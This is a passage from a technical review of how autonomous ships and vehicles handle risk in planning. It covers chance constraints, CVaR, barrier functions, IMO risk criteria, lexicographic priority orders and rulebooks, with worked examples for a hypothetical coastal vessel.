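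*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that the union bound, which its comparison method uses, becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows, because it neglects correlations. For example, if a ship runs parallel to a shoal with a position error that stays the same throughout the pass, a margin of 62 m keeps the probability of crossing the shoal's edge at 1 in 1,000. If the planner splits the pass into 100 steps and divides the 1 in 1,000 limit equally among them, each step gets 1 in 100,000. The margin then rises by 23 m to 85 m, even though splitting the pass into steps doesn't put the ship in any more danger.

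An equal split can waste risk in another way. Ono and Williams use the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall on a straight saves no time, but cutting close at a corner does. A good driver therefore leaves a wide margin on the straights and a narrow one at the corners. The researchers call this risk allocation, and their algorithm does it in rounds:

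1. Give every time step an equal share of the limit.
2. Plan the best path with the resulting margins.
3. Find the steps at which the path does not touch its margin, and take back part of the allowance they are not using.
4. Divide this among the steps at which the path does touch the margin, so that the margins there become narrower.
5. Plan again, and stop when the path hardly improves.

A new round never makes the path worse, although the algorithm may miss the best possible allocation.

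They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle, using real depth data from Monterey Bay, California. The vehicle had to stay as low as possible for 20 five-second steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the seafloor. They then checked each plan with 100,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Actual probability of a crash | Average planned height above the seafloor |
|---|---|---|
| Older bound (ellipsoidal relaxation) | Below 0.001% | 99.3 |
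| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 |
| Planning on 20 sampled runs | 8.5% | 51.1 |

The older bound met the limit easily but kept the vehicle almost twice as high as necessary. The sampling method took the vehicle lowest and broke the limit. With only 20 samples, it could check little more than whether one of them crashed. Risk allocation came within 10% of the best possible height but left about a quarter of the limit unused. If failures at different steps were independent, it would have left only a few per cent unused. Correlation is a likely reason for the difference, since a vehicle that is too low at one step will probably be too low at the next.

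Researchers use the union bound despite this loss because it replaces one difficult calculation with many easy ones. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), for example, splits a joint limit in the same way and sets the allocation during operation.

### Limiting the average of the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often something goes wrong but not how badly. Suppose an option leads to a loss of 0 with probability 0.95, a loss of 10 with probability 0.04 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.01. The mean loss is 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.4. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Here the worst 5% consists of the two losses, so the 95% CVaR is

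(0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 28

If the largest loss rises from 100 to 1,000, the probability of a loss is still 5%, so a chance constraint on that probability does not distinguish the two cases, but the CVaR rises to 208. A limit on CVaR therefore suits hazards whose severity varies widely, such as groundings, which can result in anything from scratched paint to spilled cargo.

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) places such measures between the older traditions of risk-neutral control, which considers only the average outcome, and worst-case control, which considers only the most harmful one. CVaR covers the range between them, since it equals the average outcome when the stated fraction includes all cases and approaches the worst outcome as the fraction shrinks.

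Nuñez, Wakulicz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware stochastic ship routing using constrained continuous belief tree search*, use this range to plan ocean crossings from an ensemble forecast, a set of ways the weather could develop. Their planner minimises the CVaR of fuel consumption and keeps the CVaR of safety measures below a threshold that the user sets. They argue that planning on the average forecast tends to produce economical routes with too high a chance of dangerous weather, while planning on the worst forecast wastes fuel.

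In an invented example, ten equally likely forecasts for one route give maximum wave heights of 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 9 m, and the ship's limit is 6 m. A planner that uses the mean accepts the route, because the mean is 4.2 m. A planner that uses the worst forecast rejects it at 9 m. A planner that uses the CVaR, here the average of the worst 20%, also rejects it, because that average is 7 m. If the highest wave were 6.5 m instead, the CVaR would be 5.75 m, and only the planner that uses the worst forecast would reject the route.

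On routes across the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, with real forecasts and ship performance models, the method used 2.5% to 13% less fuel than the methods tested against it. The results show that a planner can impose a CVaR limit on a long voyage without giving up fuel efficiency. Part of the saving comes from a search that concentrates on promising areas, so the effect of the limit alone cannot be determined from these figures.

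### Limits that hold on average

A ship must often make a series of decisions, each affecting the next. A Markov decision process describes this with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy specifies what to do in each state. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that keep a second expected cost, such as accumulated risk, below a limit.

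The limit therefore usually applies to the average risk over many runs. Suppose a ferry encounters fog on one crossing in ten, and its policy carries a 10% chance of a dangerously close approach in fog and none in clear weather. The average risk is 1% per crossing, so the policy meets a 1% limit, even though the risk on a foggy crossing is ten times that.

The best policy may even choose at random. If the coastal vessel's average risk must not exceed 10, it can take A on four transits out of nine and C on the other five. The average risk is then 10 and the average time is 51 minutes, four minutes less than with B. But almost half the transits carry twice the permitted risk. An owner who wants every transit to meet the limit has to rule out random choices, and the vessel then takes B.

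Ono and colleagues criticise constrained Markov decision processes because bounding an expected cost does not bound the probability of failure. This criticism applies when the constrained cost is the number of close approaches or the sum of a risk index, since many good runs can offset a few very bad ones in the average. But if the cost is 1 when the mission first fails and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of failure.

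### Margins, no-go zones and barrier functions

A limit can also be drawn on the map. A no-go zone closes an area completely, however much time or fuel crossing it would save. The planner of Gezer and colleagues, for example, never samples points in water less than 6 m deep. A fixed zone is easy to check but does not change with conditions. A risk-dependent margin expands when the wind blows towards the shore or the position fix gets worse, and contracts when conditions improve.

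Planners decide where the ship should go over the next minutes or hours. A control barrier function enforces a boundary in the faster control loops below them. It is a function *h* of the ship's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. At every moment, the controller may only use commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

where *k* is a positive constant. Let *h* be the distance to the shoal minus the required margin, and let *k* be 0.01 per second. When the ship is 300 m outside the margin, it may approach at up to 3 m/s. At 100 m it may approach at 1 m/s, and at the margin it may not get any closer. The controller picks the permitted command that is nearest to what the planner wanted, so it interferes only when it has to. A real ship cannot change its speed at once, so its barrier function must also allow for stopping distance and the limits of its thrusters.

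Gezer and colleagues point out that barrier functions do not account for how likely an accident is or how bad it would be. A designer can include both by letting the risk model set the margin, but a sudden change in the margin then causes problems. Suppose a ship is 70 m from a shoal with a margin of 62 m, and a weaker position signal raises the margin to 85 m. The ship is now 15 m inside the forbidden area without having moved, and the inequality requires it to move away at 0.15 m/s or more. If there is another shoal on the other side, there may be no command that satisfies both constraints.

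### An under-ice vehicle and a harbour planner

Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs*, apply a risk limit to the whole mission. Their underwater vehicle follows and maps the underside of sea ice. A Bayesian network estimates the current risk, and the researchers extended it into a decision network by adding the vehicle's possible actions and the usefulness of their results. The vehicle chooses the behaviour with the highest mission utility among those that keep the predicted risk within the limit.

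Some invented numbers show how this works. The limit is a 2% chance of losing the vehicle.

| Distance from the ice | Usefulness of the data | Risk, good navigation | Risk, poor navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 m | 8 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 20 m | 5 | 0.4% | 1% |

With good navigation, the vehicle works at 10 m. If its sensors deteriorate, the network updates the risk and the vehicle retreats to 20 m, where the data are poorer but the risk is acceptable. Bremnes and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, so it is still unproven under real ice. A related paper, *Intelligent Risk-Based Under-Ice Altitude Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, also extends a Bayesian network to a decision network, but uses it to choose the distance from the ice by weighing reward against risk.

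The planner developed by Gezer and colleagues applies its risk limit to every short stretch of a path. It grows a tree of sampled points from the ship to its destination, and before connecting two points, it calculates the risk index at up to three places between them. It rejects the connection if the highest value exceeds 0.15, so it would reject one with values of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.04 even though their average is 0.12. The researchers acknowledge that the planner can still miss a peak between the places it checks.

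Because the index also depends on heading and arrival time, the planner can reject a location for one path and accept it for another that arrives after a ferry has passed. It never uses rejected points in a path, but it records them, so they still contribute to a risk map of the area.

Among the permitted paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost. Each metre adds 0.1 for distance plus 90 times the risk index, and turns add more. At the limit of 0.15, a metre adds 13.6, which is 136 times as much as a metre without risk. The planner will therefore choose a 13 km detour through safe water over 100 m at the limit. The ship avoids danger mostly because of this cost, and the limit matters mainly where every alternative is risky too. The limit applies separately at each point, so unlike the methods of Ono and Williams, it does not cap the total risk of a voyage.

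The limit of 0.15 is a design parameter that is hard to relate to any outside standard. With the severity weights that Gezer and colleagues use, a single hazard reaches this value with a 15% chance of a catastrophic outcome or a 60% chance of a critical one. Because the network is uncalibrated, the limit should not be read as allowing the ship to run a 15% risk of total loss or a death. But an owner who has to meet a published safety criterion cannot use that criterion to derive the limit for such an index.

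### When no option passes

The coastal vessel has no permitted option if its limit is below 1 in 100,000. Wang and Chapman note that there may be no policy that satisfies all the constraints. This is not much of a problem at the quay, where the vessel can stay. At sea, every action has some risk, including stopping, and a rule that rejects them all gives the ship no guidance when it most needs it.

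For example, the harbour planner, as published, has no way to stop searching if the limit blocks every route to the area around the destination. Its search ends only when it has both used its budget of points and reached that area. A ship using it would need a time limit and a fallback for when time runs out.

A planner that overestimates risk may find no permitted path even when one exists. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020) reduces this problem for obstacles with flat sides. A vehicle avoids such an obstacle if it is clear of any one side, so the planner does not need to divide the permitted risk among the sides. For a four-sided obstacle, this makes the allowance four times larger than in the earlier methods the paper considers, if the planner shares the risk equally. Several obstacles together are then less likely to leave no permitted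 path.

When the danger is real, designers can soften the limit with a slack variable, which measures how far an option exceeds it. The vessel then minimises

t + K · s, where s is the larger of 0 and r − R

With a limit of 10 and a penalty *K* of 1,000 minutes per unit, A exceeds the limit by 10 units, and its total is 10,040 minutes. The vessel would wait almost seven days for a permitted option before it took A. If no permitted option will ever come, the vessel can still choose one that exceeds the limit. The penalty again trades risk against time, but only above the limit, and the designer can set it high enough that ordinary delays never justify a violation.

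Another solution is for the ship to ignore time when no option meets the limit and take the option with the lowest risk. This needs no penalty, but the ship's behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose the limit is 10 and the ship takes the fastest option, which has a risk of 9.9. If the estimate for that option rises to 10.1 and the lowest risk available is 10.05, from a slower option, the ship switches to the slower one and may lose hours to reduce risk by 0.05. A designer can reduce such jumps by treating nearly equal risks as equal.

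A ship can also switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that its designers have checked in advance, such as anchoring or holding position. The planner has to make sure a fallback will be available before the ship needs it. Before the ship enters a narrow strait, for example, the planner can require that it still be able to turn round or anchor within the risk limit if the way ahead closes. Control engineers use the term recursive feasibility for a guarantee that each permitted step leaves another permitted step after it. Planning ahead in this way is the best answer to the objection, although it makes the ship more cautious, and a sudden engine failure can still remove every option the plan relied on.

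### Who chooses the limit

Critics also object that somebody has to choose the limit. A limit of 10 in 100,000 needs justification, as a price on human life does, even though it looks more objective. Limits do have the advantage that owners and regulators already use them.

When the risk is to property, the owner can set the limit. In *Results of Expert Judgments*, Griffiths and colleagues describe a risk management process for underwater vehicles at the UK's National Oceanography Centre. The vehicle's responsible owner states an acceptable probability of loss, taking into account what it costs to buy, operate and replace the vehicle. The centre used the process for its vehicle Autosub3 in a campaign at Pine Island Glacier, Antarctica, in early 2009. *Risk analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* explains how experts judged a history of 63 faults and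 incidents. The researchers used these judgments to estimate how the vehicle's chance of surviving changed with distance. With such an estimate, a limit on the probability of loss can be converted into a limit on mission length. If, for example, a vehicle had a 1% chance of loss in every 10 km, an owner who accepted 5% could send it about 50 km.

An owner cannot set the limit alone when other people are at risk. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment, a procedure for judging proposed safety rules, give indicative criteria for an individual's annual risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for crew members and 1 in 10,000 for passengers and people ashore, and a risk below 1 in 1 million is negligible. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that further measures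 would cost far more than their benefit justifies.

This principle corrects the main weakness of a bare limit. With only a limit of 10, the coastal vessel takes B and stops looking for improvements. Under the ALARP principle, it must also consider whether C is worth the extra time. C takes five minutes longer and removes 6 units of risk, less than a minute per unit, so the owner would struggle to defend B. D takes another two hours and removes only one more unit, which the owner could more easily call disproportionate, so the vessel would take C. It must still compare risk with time, but no time saving can justify exceeding the limit.

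The IMO criteria limit a person's risk over a year, but a ship needs a limit for its next decision. Suppose the person most at risk from the coastal vessel is someone who fishes along its route, and one serious accident in 100 would kill that person. If the designer applies the criterion of 1 in 10,000 a year, the vessel may have at most one serious accident per 100 years on average. With 100 transits a year, the limit is 10 serious accidents per 100,000 transits, and B passes. With 1,000 transits a year, the limit falls to 1 per 100,000, and the vessel has to wait three hours every time. If other autonomous ships use the same route, each should get only part of the yearly allowance.

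A yearly limit also gives the operator more freedom than a limit on each transit. With 100 transits, the vessel would be allowed 1,000 units of risk a year. If it took C on 95 of them, it would use 190 units and could take A on the other five. The total would be far below the yearly limit, but on those five days everyone nearby would face twice the risk that a per-transit limit allows. An operator may want both limits, the yearly one to control the total and the per-transit one to protect people on any one day.

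The period that a limit covers also matters within a single voyage. A ship that limits the risk over the next hour to 10 units may take 60 units of risk in six hours, because every new plan starts with the full allowance. To limit risk over the whole voyage, the planner has to subtract the risk already taken from the voyage's allowance. The ship then becomes more cautious towards the end of a difficult passage, often as it approaches harbour.

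In trajectory planning for autonomous road vehicles, "maximum acceptable risk" is a limit on the risk a trajectory may impose. Applying the limit to each person matters when a manoeuvre shifts risk from one road user to another. Suppose one trajectory puts 3 units of risk on a cyclist and none on anyone else, while another puts 1 unit on each of four people. The first has the lower total, but a limit of 2 units per person rules it out. A ship in a crowded harbour shifts risk in the same way when it keeps clear of a ferry by passing close to a kayak.

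A fixed limit also depends more on the accuracy of the estimate than a ranking does. If the risk model doubles every probability, the order of the coastal vessel's options stays the same, but the estimated risk of option B rises from 8 to 16 and exceeds a limit of 10.

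## Risk in an order of priorities

A risk limit of 10 rules out A but does not distinguish between B, C and D, although B is eight times as dangerous as D. A priority order still compares them. It ranks aims and uses a lower aim only to choose between options that are equal, or nearly equal, on the higher ones. It is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

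With risk first and time second, the coastal vessel chooses as follows:

1. Find the lowest risk among the available options.
2. Keep every option whose risk exceeds this minimum by no more than a tolerance τ.
3. Take the fastest option that remains. If a third aim matters, such as fuel, keep all the options within a second tolerance of the shortest time and compare their fuel use.

The lowest risk is 1 in 100,000, for option D. The choice then depends on τ, in the same units:

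| Tolerance τ | Options kept | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1 | D | D |
| 1 to just under 7 | C, D | C |
| 7 to just under 19 | B, C, D | B |
| 19 or more | All | A |

A strict order has no tolerance, so the vessel waits. It takes C with a tolerance of 2 and B with a tolerance of 8.

Unlike a limit, the cut-off moves with the safest option. If C and D are closed, a vessel with a limit of 5 has no permitted option, while a vessel with a tolerance of 2 takes B. A priority order always selects an option, so it gives no protection when every option is dangerous. If the lowest available risk were 500 in 100,000, the vessel would accept it.

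### The case for ranking

The moral argument for a priority order is that the owner benefits when the vessel arrives early, while part of the risk falls on people in other boats, who get nothing in return. A priority order can express the view that no time saving justifies imposing that risk, which a finite weight on risk cannot.

A ranking also has the practical advantage of requiring less information than weights or limits do. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and take a lot of tuning. A limit needs a number too, and a designer may not know what level of safety is achievable. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with a priority order, a designer can specify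 the safest behaviour possible without knowing that level.

### Rulebooks

A self-driving car has many more than two aims and sometimes cannot satisfy them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do in such cases. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation.

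The score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to exceed the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. No outcome is forbidden outright, because the car must choose one even when all of them are terrible.

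A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial ranking. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the designer may leave their relation open. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if the following holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, whenever *x* breaks a rule more seriously than *y* does, it must break a more important rule less seriously than *y* does. If the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, this becomes an ordinary lexicographic order.

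In one of their cases, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. The scores are simplified to 0 and 1.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against being blocked is at the top and path length is at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with no ranking between them. The comparison goes like this:

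1. Trajectory a is blocked and the others are not. They are longer, and c and d also leave the lane, but the top rule outweighs both faults, so a is the worst.
2. Trajectories c and d have the same scores on the first three rules, and c is shorter, so c beats d.
3. Trajectory b passes too close, while c leaves the lane. Neither rule outranks the other, so the rulebook does not decide between b and c.
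4. The developer can leave this choice to the planner or add a ranking. If lane keeping comes first, b is the best. If clearance comes first, c is.

Censi and colleagues ran both complete rankings on the planner for a Renault Zoe test car, replacing the 0 and 1 with a measured clearance. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, but crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first.

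### The same method on a ship

Suppose a ship meets a ferry head-on in a channel, with a shoal to starboard. The traffic rules at sea require both vessels to turn to starboard. The designer ranks the rules in column order, with the most important on the left. All the values are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Grounding | Breaks the traffic rule | Shortfall from 200 m clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
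| Hold course | 1 | 0 | 1 | 200 m | 0 min |
| Wide turn to starboard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 m | 2 min |
| Slight turn to starboard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 m | 1 min |
| Turn to port | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 m | 2 min |

The first column eliminates holding course, the second eliminates the wide turn and the third eliminates the turn to port. The ship makes the slight turn and passes the ferry at 120 m. It breaks the clearance rule because every other manoeuvre would break a more important one. At low tide, if the slight turn also led onto the shoal, the ship would turn to port and break the traffic rule. A real planner would also consider slowing down.

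The zeros in the collision column are a simplification. A turn to port is dangerous because the ferry will probably turn to starboard, into the same water. A risk model would replace the zeros with probabilities, but two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the first column alone would determine nearly every choice.

One way to avoid this is to score each option only by how far its risk exceeds a limit. Options that meet the limit then tie on the top rule, so the ship uses the lower rules to choose between them. If no option meets the limit, the ship takes the one that exceeds it least.

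### Who sets the ranking

In another experiment, the ranking determined whether the Zoe's planner swerved or stayed in its lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when the planner was given false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

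The second ranking therefore allowed a harder impact to avoid liability, which may suit a manufacturer but does not put safety first. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their production rulebooks had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

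### Finding the smallest violation

A planner can use a rulebook to tell which of two trajectories is better, but it still has to find good ones. This search is called minimum-violation planning. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner with three aims, in order of priority: reach the destination, break the safety rules as little as possible, and take as little time as possible. It grows a tree of sampled points and records how much each branch breaks the rules.

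The planner's driving rules fall into three classes. The first forbids driving on the sidewalk, and the second forbids crossing a solid centre line. The third contains two milder rules, against driving in the wrong direction and against crossing a dotted line. Each trajectory receives one score per class, and the planner compares the scores lexicographically.

In one simulated case with no solid line, the best trajectory after 60 seconds of computing scored (0, 0, 28.3). After 120 seconds, the planner had found one that scored (0, 0, 1.6) because it drove in the wrong direction only briefly while turning into its lane. That trajectory took 215.8 units of time, compared with 88.3 for a path the planner had found through the same environment without rules. The planner chose the longer route because time ranked last among its priorities.

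The researchers also ran the planner on an autonomous golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car, then returned to its own. This shows the method can run on a real vehicle, though the test involved only low speed and a handful of rules.

The planner still used weights within the third class, where it added up the violations and counted crossing a dotted line ten times as much as a unit of time in the wrong direction. The car therefore stayed in the wrong lane between two obstacles, for a violation score of 84.1, rather than returning to its own lane between them, which would have scored 87.4. Ranking the classes meant that the designers did not have to weigh sidewalk violations against dotted-line violations, but they still had to choose relative weights for the two mildest rules.

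More recent planners also use an order of priorities. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses six ranked rules, with collision avoidance first and speed limits last. When only a lane change could prevent a collision, its planner broke the rule against crossing a dashed line. When stopping was enough, it broke the minimum speed rule and kept the vehicle in its lane. Halder and colleagues consider a car behind a broken-down vehicle. The collision-free trajectory that makes the most progress never returns to the lane, so they rank it below one that makes similar progress and does return.

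### Series of decisions

A voyage consists of many decisions, and a small tolerance in each can add up. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend the Markov decision process to ranked aims. Each aim has its own reward, and the planner works out how much reward each action is worth over the long run. In every state, it keeps the actions that are nearly optimal for the first aim and then chooses among them by the second. If the whole policy may fall short of the best value by at most δ, a single decision may fall short by only

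η = (1 − γ)δ

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of the next step's rewards relative to this step's. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 2, each decision may give up 0.02. If every decision gives up that much, the weighted total is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The bound covers the worst case, and Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax it in practice.

The ranking can also depend on the situation. In their example of a car that drives itself only on some roads, a tired driver gets a route that strictly favours those roads, and an alert driver gets a fast route, perhaps with some tolerance for a longer trip to include more of them. A ship could put risk strictly first in a harbour and allow some tolerance in open water. They also prove that no weighted sum of the rewards may select the best policy under such an order, as with option B.

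Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extended the method to situations the system can only partly observe. They tested it on the same driving problem with real road data from 10 cities, and found that graphics processors let them solve much larger problems quickly. The experiment is evidence that the method is practical on road networks, but it did not measure accidents.

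### Learning with safety first

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, so it does not need a model of how the world responds. Skalse and colleagues developed algorithms that learn to maximise a first reward and then, among the policies that do so, a second one. They proved that some of these algorithms converge to the right policy if they use a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. A designer usually cannot know that difference in advance, but they expect a small tolerance to work well anyway. The guarantee applies only to the final policy, so the system may behave dangerously while it learns.

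They compared three of their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones in several simulated environments, with ten runs each. In one environment, an agent crossed a grid towards a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 10% chance at each step of being moved in a random direction. The safest algorithm was lexicographic, but it earned no reward. The other two lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained ones and earned more reward than any constrained algorithm. The agent could therefore put safety first and still reach its goal with two of the three lexicographic algorithms.

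The results were more worrying at a simulated road junction with dense traffic, where every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully, because the algorithm still makes progress on the second aim when the first is too hard. It would be a bad way for a ship or a car to fail, because a controller that cannot learn to avoid collisions should not be in traffic. A risk limit would be one way to keep such a controller out.

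Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few existing methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal. They test their proposed fixes on benchmark problems, so learned priority orders are still far from use at sea.

### Ranking ship paths by risk

The closest maritime method, described in *Risk-based Path Planning for Preventing Collisions and Groundings* (Maidana et al., 2023), combines a risk ranking with a risk limit. The first step uses a search algorithm that finds several paths rather than only the best one. Together with a simulation of the ship and a Bayesian network for the probability of navigation accidents, the algorithm produces a list of paths ranked by risk. The second step compares these paths with preset risk acceptance criteria, and the ship follows one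 of the acceptable paths as its local plan.

For the coastal vessel, the first step would give the order D, C, B, A. A criterion of 10 would then leave D, C and B, and the vessel would not have to take D. Maidana and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an algorithm that only minimises risk can be too conservative, and operators can decide how strict the ship should be about risk. The ranking informs the choice but does not determine it, so the method is closer to a risk limit than to a strict priority order.

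In field trials, an autonomous surface vehicle named Grethe used the method to plan paths that avoided possible collisions and groundings. The trials show that a vessel can rank paths by risk during operation, but not whether a strict order of priorities would have produced better decisions.

### Tiny gains and long delays

With a strict order, the coastal vessel waits two extra hours to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and it would wait two days to remove a risk of 1 in a billion. If its options included cancelling the transit, which carries no risk, it would never leave the quay. Most people would not want this, including most of those who say that safety comes first.

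Defining the aims properly is part of the answer. Reyes Castro and colleagues put reaching the destination above the safety rules, so their car cannot satisfy the rules by staying parked. Waiting may also have risks, such as another ship hitting the vessel at anchor, and the estimate for D should include them. But neither change justifies a two-hour delay for a real gain of 1 in 100,000.

Wray and colleagues call a strict order "too rigid" because it rules out taking even a minimal risk for a large saving. Adding a tolerance corrects this, and so does scoring only the risk above a limit. Both replace the principle that safety always comes first with a weaker one that is easier to defend, that time can never justify a *large* increase in risk.

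### The price of a tolerance

Critics can reply that a tolerance brings back the trade-off in a cruder form. With a tolerance of 2, the vessel accepts 2 extra units of risk to save one minute but rejects 2.1 extra units to save a week. With a weight, the extra risk it accepts would be proportional to the time saved. The designer can reduce the problem by adding risk again as a lower-priority aim, so that the vessel chooses the less risky option when times are nearly equal, but the abrupt change from accepting to rejecting risk at the tolerance limit remains.

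A tolerance can also make choices intransitive, meaning that preferences run in a circle. Suppose the coastal vessel has a tolerance of 6 and compares its options in pairs:

- B beats C, because their risks differ by 6 and B is faster.
- C beats D, because their risks differ by 1 and C is faster.
- D beats B, because their risks differ by 7, which is more than the tolerance.

The algorithm avoids the circle by comparing every option with the safest one. It keeps C and D and selects C. But if D is no longer available, C becomes the safest option, which brings B within the tolerance, and the vessel switches to B. Losing D, which the vessel was not going to take, therefore quadruples its risk. If a ship replans often, its risk could gradually rise as it passes safe options, even though each new plan stays within the tolerance.

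Fixed bands prevent this. If the designer treats all risks from 0 to 5 as equal, and all risks above 5 up to 10 as equal, C and D are in the first band and B is in the second. The vessel then takes C whether or not D is available. Halder and colleagues similarly round each violation to a fixed set of levels, though for computational reasons, and pack the levels into one number with the most important rule in the leading digits. The drawback of bands is that risks of 4.9 and 5.1 count as different, while 0.1 and 4.9 count as equal.

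### Rankings that change with noise

An error that doubles every estimate leaves a ranking unchanged, but errors that differ between options can reverse it. Suppose only C and D are open, and each estimate has an independent error, typically a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The model then ranks C as safer than D about 24% of the time. With a strict order, the vessel leaves early in those cases and waits in the rest, so whether it loses two hours depends on random error. With a single cost and a weight of 5, the vessel would take C even if the two estimates were swapped.

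A tolerance changes where this problem occurs but does not remove it. If the vessel treats risks within a factor of three as equal, it should always take C, since C has only twice the risk of D. But the estimates will differ by more than a factor of three about 34% of the time, and the vessel will then wait. With a wider tolerance, this would happen less often, but the vessel would ignore larger differences that may be real.

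A tolerance stated as a factor, unlike a fixed amount, admits the same options if the model scales every risk estimate equally. If every estimate doubles, a fixed tolerance of 8 no longer admits B, but a factor of eight still does. Skalse and colleagues suggest a proportional tolerance when the scale of a reward is unknown. However, when the safest option has almost no risk, a factor again forces long delays for tiny reductions in risk, so a designer may want to accept options that are within either tolerance.

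Kristensen and colleagues found in their trials that the choice of risk metric affected the results. A strict order of priorities is also especially sensitive to this choice, because the metric at the top almost entirely determines the decision.

During a voyage, small errors in the risk estimates can also make a ship switch back and forth between two plans as it updates them. Designers can prevent this by having the ship keep its current plan until another is clearly better, for example when the other plan's estimated risk is less than half that of the current one. The ship will sometimes miss a small improvement, but other vessels will find its movements easier to predict.

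## Risk expressed in rules and formal specifications

Designers have to write rules before they can rank them by priority. They can also rely mainly on rules that specify the vessel's required speeds, distances and headings, and use a risk estimate only to determine when a rule applies or how strict it is.

Suppose the coastal vessel must follow two rules: stay at least 500 m from any shoal, and keep below 10 knots past the harbour entrance. Option A breaks the first rule by passing too close to a shoal, and option B breaks the second by passing the entrance at 12 knots. The vessel can then choose C, the fastest remaining option, without using any probabilities. If the speed limit applies only when a risk model estimates that traffic is dense, the vessel can take B when traffic is light.

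### Fixed rules and live estimates

A rule can come entirely from a risk analysis that engineers carry out before the ship sails. In the STPA described earlier, one unsafe control action was a route update that comes too late. A late update does no harm if the ship can still stop before it reaches the obstacle, which gives the constraint

v · τ + v² / (2a) ≤ D

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the reaction time, *a* the deceleration and *D* the distance at which the ship detects obstacles. With a reaction time of 10 seconds, a deceleration of 0.05 m/s² and a detection distance of 300 m in thick fog, the highest permitted speed is 5 m/s. The inequalities that *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* turns into penalties could also serve as rules of this kind.

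A fixed speed limit has to allow for the worst conditions, so the ship would keep to 5 m/s all year. If it recalculates the limit from the current detection distance, it may travel at 10 m/s when it can detect obstacles at 1,100 m.

A rule can also use the output of a risk model, for example "slow down when the probability of late detection exceeds 10%". In the small Bayesian network from the first section, this probability is 15% at high speed in dense traffic, so the ship slows down. The probability then falls to 5%, the rule no longer applies, and the ship speeds up again. To prevent this cycle, the rule has to use the probability of late detection if the ship *were* at high speed, whatever its present speed.

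Fixed rules fail when the analysts overlooked a scenario. Rules that use a risk estimate can fail for the same reason, or because the estimate is wrong when the system applies the rule.

### The give-way duty as a formula

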